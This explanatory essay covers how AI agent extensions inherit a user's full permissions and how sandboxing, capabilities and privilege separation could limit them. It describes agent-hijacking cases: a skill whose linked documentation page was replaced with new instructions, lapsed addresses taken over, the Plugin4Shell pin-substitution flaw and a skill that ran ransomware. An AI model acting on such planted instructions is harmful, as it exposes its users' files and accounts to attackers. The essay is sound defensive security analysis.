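# How a compromised extension inherits an AI agent's permissions, and how privilege separation can limit it

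## What an agent extension is and whose permissions it uses

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools on a user's behalf. A chatbot can explain how to file an invoice, while an agent can open the mailbox, find the invoice and file it. The model itself produces only text. When that text contains a request to read a file or send a message, the ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request, returns the result to the model and waits for the next request. The harness also loads add-ons and asks the user for approval.

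The harness, not the model, holds the permissions. It usually runs under the user's account, and it keeps the passwords and access tokens for whatever mail, calendar or company systems the user has connected.

An extension is any third-party add-on to an agent. People install extensions for much the same reason they install apps, and the technologist Kostakis Bouzoukas (2026) compares the marketplaces that list them to an app store for actions in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*. Most extensions on a user's own machine act with the user's permissions, usually all of them.

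### Forms of extension

Extensions come in several forms, and a single package can combine them. Two of these forms use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format introduced in November 2024 that agents use to find and call outside tools.

| Form | What it contains | Where its code runs | Whose account it runs under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and optional scripts and reference files | Wherever the agent runs its commands | The user's, unless the product confines it |
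| Plugin | A package of components for the harness: skills, hooks, MCP servers, sometimes program code | In separate processes or inside the harness's own process | The user's |
| Hook | A command tied to an event, such as the moment before each tool call | On the machine where the harness runs | The user's |
| Local MCP server | A program that offers tools to the agent | On the user's machine | The user's |
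| Remote MCP server | The same kind of program, at a network address | On its operator's machine | The operator's, plus any account access the user grants it |

Skills differ from other extensions because their essential part is prose. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only a name, a description of up to 1,024 characters and a body of instructions in any format. The agent reads the name and description at startup and the rest only when a task seems to call for it. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products have since adopted it. If the instructions point to a bundled script, the agent runs it and the model receives only the output, not the source code.

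What that script can reach depends on the product and how it is configured. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (an enforced limit on the files, network and processes a program can reach) on Anthropic's developer interface, but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code now also has isolation modes that users can turn on.

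A Claude Code plugin is a folder that can contain skills, hooks, MCP servers and definitions of helper agents, and Anthropic says of its permissions that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you." OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Its *Plugin internals* explains that native plugins run inside the harness's process, without a sandbox and with the same privileges as OpenClaw's core code, and warns that a malicious one amounts to arbitrary code execution inside that process. Letta Code, another agent, also has in-process add-ons. According to Letta's *Mods*, these can add permission policies, so third-party code can help set the rules for what the harness allows.

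A hook runs when an event occurs, whether or not the model would have chosen to run it. Some hooks send a description of the event to a web address or ask a model a question, but the simplest kind runs a shell command. Anthropic warns that these commands run with the user's full permissions and can change or delete any file the user can. They also inherit Claude Code's environment variables, where many developers keep keys.

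MCP servers can be local or remote. A local server is a program that runs on the user's machine with the user's access to it. A remote server cannot directly access the user's disk, but it receives what the agent sends to its tools, along with any access to online accounts that the user grants. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024 were similar. Their code ran entirely on their publishers' servers and could receive only the typed requests listed in advance in a manifest, a file of declarations. A remote server's replies still go to the same model that directs the user's other tools, so a reply can influence what the agent does with files the server cannot access.

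### The chain of trust

For example, a bookkeeper at a small firm might save suppliers' invoices in one folder and use an extension to copy their dates and totals into one spreadsheet. The extension is a skill, made up of a page of instructions and a short script. It only needs to read that folder and write to that spreadsheet.

The bookkeeper's agent has much more access. It can read and send mail from the mailbox, open anything in the home folder, and use the calendar and a browser already logged in to the sites the firm uses. It also has a shell, the command line, through which it can start any program the bookkeeper could.

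The bookkeeper trusts the agent and so gives it these things. The agent trusts the extension, in that it follows the extension's instructions and runs its script, so the extension can use what the bookkeeper gave the agent. Nobody decided that an invoice copier should be able to send mail. That ability results from two separate decisions, each reasonable, and is one source of the consent gap, the difference between what a user believes they approved at installation and what the extension can then do.

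An ordinary operating system decides what a process may open by checking whose account started it, so a program that an agent launches gets the agent's permissions by default. When the agent launches the invoice script, the script runs under the bookkeeper's account and has the same file permissions as the bookkeeper's own word processor, even though a stranger wrote the script.

Bouzoukas imagines a similar case. A finance team installs an extension that promises to reconcile invoices. It requests broad access to email and files, which looks reasonable in context. A week later a supplier calls about a confidential attachment that has gone astray, and nobody can tell which extension ran or what it sent. The record is missing because, if every extension acts as the user, the operating system cannot distinguish an extension's actions from the user's.

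### Authority and least privilege

In security engineering, a program's authority is everything it can do with the accounts, files, keys and network access it holds. The invoice script's authority is ambient, meaning that it applies to whatever the script does, without the script having to name the right it is using. When the script tries to open a file by name, the operating system allows it if the bookkeeper may open that file. The script doesn't have to declare that it is opening the file to copy invoices, and the operating system has no way to hold it to that purpose.

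*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection, and one of them, least privilege, applies directly to this arrangement. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." The reasons have as much to do with accidents as with attackers. A program with few privileges does little damage when it goes wrong, and when someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to examine. For example, if a strange message is sent from the bookkeeper's mailbox, an investigator has to check only the mail program if nothing else can send mail, but every extension if they all can.

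Saltzer and Schroeder also asked for complete mediation, a check of authority on every access to every object. They noted that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. If an operating system attributes the script's requests to the bookkeeper, it checks them against the bookkeeper's authority instead of the script's.

Least privilege is harder to apply to the agent than to the extension because it requires someone to know what the job is. The invoice copier's job is fixed, and its needs can be stated in one sentence. The agent's job is whatever the bookkeeper thinks of next, which is why people give it access to a whole mailbox. Saltzer and Schroeder saw their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and a breach as a symptom that calls for careful review. Such a review may find an agent's broad authority justified, but the same authority would be much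 harder to justify for an invoice copier.

### Hardy's compiler

A program can also misuse its permissions when none of the programs involved is malicious. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and customers could name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write these to a file in its own system directory and gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that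 directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody else granted the licence. Checking file names would not have helped much, because customers had good reason to send output to other directories, some people could legitimately write to the system directory, and a list of forbidden names would need a new entry whenever anyone added a sensitive file. Hardy located the fault in the compiler's authority, which came from both the customer who ran it and the licence for its home directory. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use when it wrote a file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

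Such a program is called a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them. The bookkeeper's agent fits this description closely. It takes direction from the bookkeeper, the text of the invoice skill and, in practice, whatever else it reads, and it sends messages with the same mailbox access whichever of these prompted them. The compiler's problem was easier because the file name arrived in a field meant for file names, whereas Li and colleagues point out that a skill's instructions and the data it works on reach the model as the same kind of text.

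Hardy also briefly mentions a related problem, the Trojan horse. A program runs with the authority of whoever runs it, so a hostile program can use that authority directly, without a deputy. The invoice skill could do harm either way. Its script runs as the bookkeeper and can read the home folder by itself, while its instructions have no effect until the agent acts on them. Confining the script may therefore leave the agent as open to bad instructions as before.

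### Two remedies

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that names one resource and permits one kind of use of it. The idea is older than his story, and an introduction on the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces it, probably, to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in the directory. The customer would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over. Because the token that names a file also carries the permission to write to it, the compiler cannot use one party's permission on the other party's file. The invoice extension would receive one token for reading the folder and one for writing the spreadsheet, and without a token for the mailbox it could not send mail. Hardy reports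 that systems built this way were usually smaller than conventional ones and performed very well, but he gives no measurements and was senior architect at the company behind one of them, KeyKOS. He also thought that capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, because some attempts to add them to older mechanisms had combined the disadvantages of both. If he is right, adding capabilities to agents will be difficult, because agents run on ordinary operating systems.

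Privilege separation divides a program into parts with different authority, so that taking over one part does not yield the rest. The standard example is OpenSSH, software for logging in to remote computers. Its server used to need superuser rights throughout a session, so one exploitable bug could give a stranger the whole machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server into a small monitor that keeps the rights and a child process that handles network traffic and has no rights until the user has logged in. When the child requests a privileged operation, the monitor checks whether it is allowed at that stage of the login. If it is, the monitor carries it out and returns the result; otherwise, the monitor shuts down. For instance, the child never receives the server's private key and can only request signatures made with it. The change left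 two thirds of the source code running without special privilege and added a few thousandths of a second to a login. It would also have limited the damage from several flaws already discovered, including one in a third-party compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. OpenSSH has since made the separation mandatory.

The compression library is the closest parallel to an agent extension, because it is third-party code running inside a trusted program. But once the user has logged in, the child process has all of that user's rights, so an attacker who controls it can do whatever the user can. This is acceptable for a login service, whose purpose is to give users full access to their own accounts. It is a problem for the bookkeeper, because the invoices, mailbox, calendar and browser all belong to one person, and the separation Provos and colleagues made between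 ordinary users and the superuser does not isolate them from each other.

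## Why phone apps and browser extensions reach less

On an ordinary Linux computer, each person has a user ID, and every program they start runs under it. Android runs on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but gives each app its own user ID, so the mechanism that normally separates people separates one person's programs instead. Google's Chrome browser limits each extension to a list of websites. On both platforms, an add-on starts with almost no access and must request more, whereas a typical agent extension starts with all of the user's access.

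### How Android confines an app

The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that Android assigns each app a unique user ID, runs it in its own process and gives it a private directory that belongs to that ID. If the app tries to open another app's private files, the kernel compares the app's ID with the files' owner and blocks access. The kernel applies this check to every process above it, whatever language the app is written in. A hostile app generally has to compromise the kernel to escape the sandbox.

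Android uses permissions to protect resources that belong to no single app, such as the camera, the contact list and the ability to send text messages. The developer lists the permissions an app needs in a file packaged with it, the user approves or refuses them, and the system checks for the permission when the app tries to use the resource. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that the operating system makes this check in the same way for every app, whatever the app's own code does. A developer therefore cannot leave out the check, whether by mistake or on purpose.

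An app that needs a document from elsewhere can ask Android to show a file chooser, and the app receives access to the document the user picks. This is close to the remedy Hardy proposed for his compiler, because choosing the file also grants permission to use it. If the bookkeeper's invoice copier were an Android app, it could read the invoices the bookkeeper had picked, but it could not open the mailbox, which belongs to a different app with a different ID.

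Android's developers tightened the sandbox over several releases. Android 8.0 limited the requests an app may make to the kernel. Apps could once make their own files readable by every other app, which led to data leaks and confused deputy flaws. Android 9 forbade this for apps built for that version or later. Android 10 removed apps' direct view of shared folders, such as the one for photos.

### How Chrome confines an extension

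Browser extensions once had as much freedom as agent extensions have now. Firefox extensions could read and write any of the user's files and start new programs. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than full privileges. They worried less about hostile extensions than about bugs in well-meaning developers' extensions that a malicious website could exploit. Their proposed design became the basis of Chrome's extension system, which uses permissions, divides each extension into parts, and puts a barrier between extensions and web pages.

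An extension's developer lists in a manifest the browser functions it will use and the websites it will work on, which Chrome calls host permissions. Google's *Declare permissions* describes how host permissions govern reading a site's cookies, watching its network traffic and placing scripts in its pages. Before installation, Chrome warns the user about the more serious requests with messages such as "Read and change your data on google.com." An extension can request some permissions later, when it needs them. Extensions from the store can't access files on the computer unless the user turns on that access for each one.

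These limits still apply if somebody takes over the extension. Suppose the bookkeeper used a Chrome extension that copied invoices from one supplier's website into an online spreadsheet. Its manifest would name those two sites. An attacker who stole the developer's account could push an update that read and changed both sites, but the manifest would not give it access to the webmail open in the next tab. If the update requested more permissions, the browser would disable the extension until the user agreed to them, according to the *Extensions Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based.

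Chrome splits an extension into content scripts, which run in web pages, and a privileged core, which can use the browser's functions. The split resembles the one in OpenSSH. Google advises developers to write the core as if an attacker might have written any message from a content script, and to keep secrets out of content scripts.

The barrier between extensions and pages is called isolated worlds. Boodman (2010), in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, explains that a content script and the page's own scripts can both see and change the page, but neither can access the other's internal objects, so privileges do not leak by accident from one to the other. The barrier mostly protects the extension. Chromium's developers call it a soft boundary and do not intend it to protect a page from an extension, which can act freely on any site it has permission for.

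Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, tested how well the design worked. They reviewed 100 extensions, half of them the most popular and half chosen at random, and built attacks to confirm each flaw. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions, and in 27 extensions the flaw lay in the privileged core. Only three had a flaw in a content script, so isolated worlds largely worked. Permissions significantly reduced the severity of half of the core flaws. If isolated worlds had failed, the division into parts would have protected only 62% of extensions, because the developers of the rest had undone it, deliberately or by mistake. Requiring developers to split their programs therefore does not ensure that they split the privileges sensibly.

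### Where both models fall short

Carlini and colleagues left malicious extensions out of their study and thought that stopping them required quite different methods, such as scanning the store and warning users. A permission system limits what an extension can reach, but any extension can misuse the access it was given. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) reports 154 previously unreported malicious extensions among 5,551 AI-themed ones launched between January and mid-September of that year, all subject to Chrome's rules.

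An extension's permissions are also only as narrow as its developer requests. In a 2022 crawl of 101,414 Chrome extensions, *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) found 12,576, about one in eight, that could place scripts on any web page. At least 55 of them had half a million users or more. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) found that 54.8% of extensions with permission to use cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in to a site, could read every cookie in the browser.

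Some extensions, such as password managers, need such access because they have to work on every site, but many ask for more than they use. Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, compared the permissions in 136,018 browser extensions' manifests with the functions their code called, and found that fewer than two in five kept to least privilege. Since version 70, Chrome has let users restrict an extension to chosen sites or to the moments when they click on it, according to Google's *User controls for host permissions*. An extension can also get around the browser's limits with help from other software, for instance by sending instructions to an AI agent on the same machine.

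Both platforms ask the user to judge the requests, and the best-known study of how people do so is discouraging. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In both groups 17% paid attention to permissions when installing apps, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. When the online respondents were asked to choose what three permission warnings allowed an app to do, only 3% got all three right. But a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe an occasion when permissions had led them to cancel an installation, and Felt and colleagues concluded that the system was neither a total success nor a complete failure.

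The study tested the old installation screens, which listed every permission an app requested and made users accept all of them or not install the app. Android 6.0 later let users decide on permissions one at a time, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. The study measured how well permissions warn users, but permissions also limit what an app can do. An app that never requested permission to send text messages cannot send them, even if the user installed it without reading the screen. A user who installed the invoice skill the same way would have no such protection.

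### Counting the ways out

One way to compare these arrangements is to count leak paths. A leak needs a store of private information that the extension can read and a channel it can use to send information out. Each pairing of a store and a channel is one path, so the number of paths is the number of stores times the number of channels.

The invoice copier needs to read one folder and write one spreadsheet on the same computer. With only that access and no network, it has one store and no channel for sending data out, which makes 0 paths. If it inherits the agent's access, it can read four stores (the mailbox, the home folder, the calendar and the websites where the browser is logged in) and send information out through three channels (mail, web requests and any program it starts from the shell), which makes 4 × 3 = 12 paths.

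| What the invoice copier can use | Stores | Channels | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice folder, no network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The invoice folder and web requests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything the agent can use | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| The same, after the firm connects its chat service | 5 | 4 | 20 |

The last row shows why the number of paths climbs so quickly. A chat service holds private messages and can also send them, so connecting it adds both a store and a channel. Because the count is the number of stores multiplied by the number of channels, removing every channel brings it to 0 however many stores remain. Removing only one of the agent's three channels still leaves eight paths.

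The count is a rough measure of reach. An attacker needs only one path, so 12 paths are not twelve times as dangerous as 1. The channels also overlap, because a program started from the shell can make web requests. A count of 0 rules out a leak but not other damage. The confined copier could still write a wrong total into the spreadsheet, and if the spreadsheet were online and shared with outsiders, writing to it would itself be a channel. The 0 also assumes the whole extension is confined. If only the script were sandboxed, the skill's instructions would still have access to the agent's 12 paths.

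### The objection from npm and code editors

Software developers may find this unremarkable. The packages they install from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code, and the extensions they add to editors such as Visual Studio Code ordinarily run with the full rights of the developer's own account. Developers may therefore see a malicious skill as another piece of untrusted software, which people should treat with the same care as the rest. They are right about a skill's script, since the invoice script can reach whatever an npm package could reach on the bookkeeper's computer.

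Access can be harmful even when other software has the same access. The old Firefox extensions had it too, and 22 of the 25 that Barth and colleagues examined did not need it. Browsers have since moved away from that arrangement. According to Carlini and colleagues, by 2012 Safari had adopted a platform identical to Chrome's, and Firefox had a new kit for building extensions in separate parts.

Agents also differ from npm and code editors in how many services they are already logged in to. A hostile npm package can search a disk for saved keys, but it must then work out what each key opens. An agent's connections to mail, calendar and company systems already work, and the model has a description of how to use each one.

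Huang and colleagues studied how MCP servers guard such connections by analysing the code of 6,137 servers and running some of them to check the results. In 2,846 servers (46.4%), authorization was missing, or the server stored it after the first approval and reused it for later requests, whoever made them. Android has one system that performs these checks, while each MCP server's developer has to write their own. The figure counts weak checks rather than attacks, and on a machine where only one agent can contact a server, a different program may never get to reuse an authorization. But a stricter check on the caller would not help the bookkeeper much, because a request that the invoice skill prompts comes from the bookkeeper's own agent and would pass the check.

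The clearest difference is that an agent extension can do harm through text alone. An npm package has to contain or fetch the code that does the damage, and a reviewer can look for that code. A skill can consist entirely of instructions, which the agent carries out with its own legitimate tools. A reviewer can read them, but Li and colleagues note that this does not reveal everything they might lead an agent to do across all the requests a user could make. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending a query and its values through separate channels, so that a value is never run as a command. Skills have no such separation. The weakness also extends beyond the agent's own add-ons, because the documentation in an ordinary npm package can influence an agent that reads it.

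Agents also work unattended, but so do the servers that build and test software, which install npm packages. Agents differ from these servers in whose account is at stake and how visible misuse would be. A bookkeeper who sends every message by hand may notice a strange one in the outbox, but could easily miss it if an agent handles the mailbox overnight and sends messages as part of its job.

The objection applies to an extension's code but not to its instructions. An agent's unattended work and logins that stay active make a familiar problem larger, and they do the most damage when combined with those instructions.

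### Why the earliest agent extensions were the most confined

Agent extensions have not always had this much reach. Li and colleagues compared ChatGPT plugins, MCP and skills on nine dimensions. They rated a dimension as mitigated if the design itself prevents the exposure, partly exposed if protection depends on the agent's software behaving correctly, and exposed if nothing enforces a limit. The worst rating, critically exposed, is for designs that also make the problem worse, for example by hiding it from the user. A range of ratings means that products differ.

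| Dimension | ChatGPT plugins | MCP | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format that tells the agent what the extension does | Mitigated | Partly exposed | Exposed |
| Separation of instructions from data | Mitigated | Partly exposed | Critically exposed |
| Binding declaration of what the extension uses | Mitigated | Partly exposed | Exposed |
| Scope and duration of the user's approval | Mitigated | Exposed | Critically exposed |
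| Where the code runs | Mitigated | Partly exposed to exposed | Partly exposed to exposed |
| Isolation while running | Mitigated | Partly exposed to exposed | Partly to critically exposed |
| Breadth of resources within reach | Mitigated | Partly exposed to exposed | Partly to critically exposed |
| Review before publication | Mitigated | Exposed | Exposed |
| Skill needed to write one | High | Medium | Low |

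The last row is not a security rating, although if anybody can write an extension, an attacker can too. The other ratings are one team's judgements from published specifications and product documentation, not measurements, and at least one looks generous. Li and colleagues give plugins the top rating for separating instructions from data because a plugin's reply could not add to the operations available to the model. But a reply could still influence which operations the model chose, including those of another plugin.

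Even with that reservation, plugins rank as the most confined. A plugin ran on its publisher's server, so a hostile one could not open files on the user's computer, and its manifest limited it much as a Chrome manifest limits an extension. Users turned plugins on for one conversation at a time, and OpenAI put each one through automated and human review before listing it in the store. The bookkeeper's invoice copier could hardly have worked as a plugin, because it could not have read a folder on the bookkeeper's disk.

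That restriction helps explain why plugins did not last. To write one, a developer had to describe a web service in a formal specification and run a server for it, and a plugin could not express a procedure with many steps. Few developers or users adopted them. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and closed the system on 9 April.

MCP, which followed, saved developers work, since connecting ten agents to twenty tools could otherwise require 200 separate integrations. It kept typed requests, but its declarations cover only the tools a server offers, not the files or network addresses the server uses. Skills removed the need to write a server, but also removed the typed requests. Each change made extensions more useful and easier to write but gave up some confinement.

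A product can restore some of that confinement by choosing where a skill's code runs and putting it in a sandbox, and some products already do. The first four rows of the table are harder to fix because they depend on the skill format, and skills do worst on those rows. Li and colleagues argue that the missing declaration also undermines the sandbox. The invoice skill doesn't have to declare that it needs one folder and one spreadsheet, so neither the bookkeeper nor an auditing tool can tell whether a sandbox is tight enough.

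## What installing an extension grants, and for how long

The bookkeeper installs the invoice skill based on a short description and perhaps a glance at the instructions. The approval holds for every later session and covers whatever the agent can do at the time. Li and colleagues express the gap between what a user approves and what a skill receives as a set difference.

### The consent gap as a formula

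A is the set of actions the agent can take, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting other programs. D is the set of actions the skill declares, in its description or in optional fields of its instruction file. The skill format does not require D to be complete or the harness to restrict the skill to D. An installed skill can therefore direct the agent to take any action in A. The excess is A − D, the set of actions in A that the skill does not declare.

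For the invoice skill, the calculation looks like this:

| Resource | Open to the agent (A) | Declared by the skill (D) | Excess (A − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder | Read, change | Read | Change |
| Invoice spreadsheet | Read, change | Change | Read |
| Other files in the home folder | Read, change | None | Read, change |
| Mailbox | Read, send | None | Read, send |
| Calendar | Read, change | None | Read, change |
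| Websites where the browser is logged in | Read, submit | None | Read, submit |
| Shell | Start programs | None | Start programs |
| Number of actions | 13 | 2 | 11 |

The figure of 11 depends on how finely one divides the actions, and a program started from the shell could also do what several other rows list. The last column is more informative than the count. Even in the invoice folder, which the skill declares, the agent can alter or delete invoices that the skill is only supposed to read.

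A also grows over time. Connecting the firm's chat service would add two actions and raise the excess to 13, without any change to the skill and without anyone asking the bookkeeper whether the skill should have access to the chat.

In December 2025 the security research team Cato CTRL demonstrated that an extension can use its excess permissions for actions far removed from its declared purpose. According to Li and colleagues, the team built a skill described as a GIF converter. Once a user approved it, the skill used the agent's file and network access to download and run ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

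The formula is an imperfect measure of danger because it counts what a skill did not declare, rather than what it does not need. If the invoice skill's description also mentioned searching the mailbox for invoices and sending reminders to suppliers, the excess would fall from 11 to 9, but the bookkeeper would be no safer. An honest author who writes a vague description can leave a larger excess than a dishonest author who writes a thorough one. D is also hard to determine when it consists of prose. Li and colleagues point out that checking whether a page of instructions stays within its stated purpose requires a much more precise statement of that purpose than a description provides.

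The gap shrinks if a sandbox reduces A or if products enforce the declaration, making D binding. Claude Code's isolation modes reduce A for users who turn them on. The skill format has an optional field for naming permitted tools, but it is binding only in products that choose to enforce it.

### Why one approval goes so far

An approval for a skill does not expire. A bookkeeper who installs the invoice copier in January to prepare the annual accounts still has it in June, and the agent will use it whenever a request seems to match the skill's description.

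The approval also covers every action, from reading an invoice to deleting the whole folder, although the bookkeeper could easily recover from the first and perhaps not from the second. Some harnesses prompt the user for confirmation before risky actions, but the skill format does not require it.

Finally, the approval survives changes to the skill's content. Li and colleagues observe that trust is tied to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its files. The original approval therefore also covers later edits to the instructions, including edits by someone who has taken over the author's account. Chrome disables an extension whose update requests more permissions until the user agrees to them, but a skill's update doesn't need to request more, because the old version could already direct the agent to do anything in A.

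These properties do more harm together than they would separately. If the approval lapsed after each session, a harmful edit would have to get past the user again. If it covered only the invoice folder and the spreadsheet, a harmful edit could damage the accounts but not send mail. Asking for a new approval after every change would help somewhat, but only if people read the request, and most of the Android users Felt and colleagues studied did not.

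### What can change after review

Someone who reviews an extension before installing it sees the files as they are on that day. What the agent later reads and runs can differ in several ways:

| What changes | Who can change it | Do the installed files change? |
|---|---|---|
| The extension's own files | The author, or anyone who takes over the author's account or repository | Yes, at the next update |
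| A software package that a script downloads without specifying a version | The package's publisher | No |
| A web page or program to which the instructions link | Whoever controls the address | No |

Changes to the extension's own files are the most familiar case. Li and colleagues cite the security firm Snyk, which found skills that were harmless at first but built to receive harmful content once enough people had installed them. The software company Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plugin updates have no fixed version and no check on their content, so a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its repository holds at that moment. A marketplace can prevent this by pinning each plugin to one reviewed version, but users then wait longer for the author's fixes.

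Pinning the extension keeps its own files fixed, but outside packages and linked pages can still change. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, sent the agent to outside sources of instructions that the survey classed as untrusted. Those skills accounted for 6.7 million installations. Many of the links probably lead to ordinary documentation, so the survey measures how many skills someone could change from outside, not how many attempts people have made.

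### AIR's replaced page

AIR, a company that sells security products for agents, tested what happens when a linked page changes. Its report, published on 22 June 2026, describes a skill that offered to build a company's landing page after a short interview about the brand. The skill's files contained no harmful code, but they linked to a page that the agent was to consult during set-up. AIR controlled that page, which appeared to be the documentation for a real Google design tool.

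AIR placed the skill in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). Every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill safe. AIR then replaced the contents of the linked page, and agents that later used the skill followed the new contents as set-up instructions. The agents acted with their users' permissions, under an approval that the users had given before the new contents existed.

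AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, the software trainer Johannes Hoppe (2026) traced the skill's path into the marketplace through public records on the code-hosting site GitHub. He confirmed that the file existed and that the marketplace accepted it, but the count of agents comes only from AIR. He also found the file still online in September. AIR has since written that it "seized control" of these agents, which overstates what the test did, since the replacement page only collected each user's email address. The test did show that the agents would follow instructions nobody had reviewed. How much damage worse instructions could have done depends on what each agent had permission to do.

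Hoppe gives a reason not to blame the reviewers. Almost every line of the skill would have been good practice in a legitimate one. A tool that is still changing needs up-to-date documentation, and an agent that reads it before installing anything is doing what a careful programmer would do. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have had to know the correct one to notice.

AIR's next project, SkillJacking, concerned skills whose authors may have done nothing wrong. It found 925 skills in use that relied on outside addresses nobody controlled any longer. According to *Partnering with Air*, an announcement by AIR's investor Sequoia Capital, AIR registered those addresses itself and so gained control over the roughly 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. A user could have chosen a reputable author, read every file and still have been exposed, because the registration of a web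 address that a skill relies on can lapse.

### Plugin4Shell

AIR's third disclosure concerned pinning itself. A plugin marketplace is essentially a catalogue that lists where the harness should fetch each plugin, often from a Git repository. Git, the standard software for tracking versions of code, gives every saved version a 40-character identifier, and the catalogue can specify the identifier of the version that someone reviewed. The harness should then install only that version.

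On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that four major coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. The substituted plugin would run with the employee's access to files and internal systems.

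An attacker could do this only by controlling the plugin's repository, through a dishonest author, a stolen account or a change of ownership. Pinning exists to protect users in exactly those situations, so the flaw removed the protection where people were relying on it. It most affected careful users who had installed only reviewed plugins from a marketplace they trusted.

AIR called the flaw "zero-click" because the victim did not have to do anything. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, update plugins in the background by default. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the substitution could reach an already installed plugin when the marketplace moved its pin to a newer version. The attacker therefore still had to wait for, or cause, a change in the catalogue. AIR had working demonstrations against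 all four agents, but its headline figure of "millions of agents affected" refers to the number of people who use the products, not the number of compromised machines.

AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Their responses differed widely:

| Agent | Fix | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June; its release notes do not mention it |
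| Codex (OpenAI) | Version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's list of changes names the new check; AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | None found by 27 September | GitHub said its own site blocks the misleading version names that the attack needs |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | None planned | Google is retiring the product and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity |

The dates and most of the details come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages. It found no advisory from any of the four vendors and no entry for the flaw in the public register of vulnerabilities. A company that relies on release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install Claude Code 2.1.179 quickly.

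GitHub's answer is correct about its own site. However, IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports AIR's reply that Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere, and that some other hosts allow such names. GitHub's documentation describes a pinned Copilot plugin as immune to later changes in the repository. Google's advice to move to Antigravity avoids the flaw because, according to Help Net Security, Antigravity lacks the plugin pinning system that the attack relies on. Users who move to it therefore still have no working way to pin plugins.

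*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line of code that compares the version on disk with the pinned version and stops if they differ. The fix has to go into the agent, because the agent fetches the code. A marketplace could list only plugins hosted on sites that block misleading names, but AIR notes that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not help with Gemini CLI, which had a different form of the flaw.

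A working pin would not have stopped AIR's June test, because the skill's files never changed. An organisation that wants both protections has to pin the extension and control which outside pages and packages it can use.

### What remains after removal

A marketplace can take down a harmful extension's listing, but installed copies may keep working. Li and colleagues found no mechanism in the skill format for extending a withdrawal to machines that already have the skill. In a July 2026 campaign, copies of malicious skills therefore remained on users' machines and in other repositories after the hosts removed the originals.

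Other software makers can disable an extension remotely after it is installed. When JetBrains, which makes programming editors, discovered malicious AI plugins in its marketplace, it marked them as broken on its servers, and each user's editor disabled them at the next restart. The plugins had worked as advertised while targeting the keys for AI services that developers typed into the settings, and disabling the plugins could not recover any keys already stolen.

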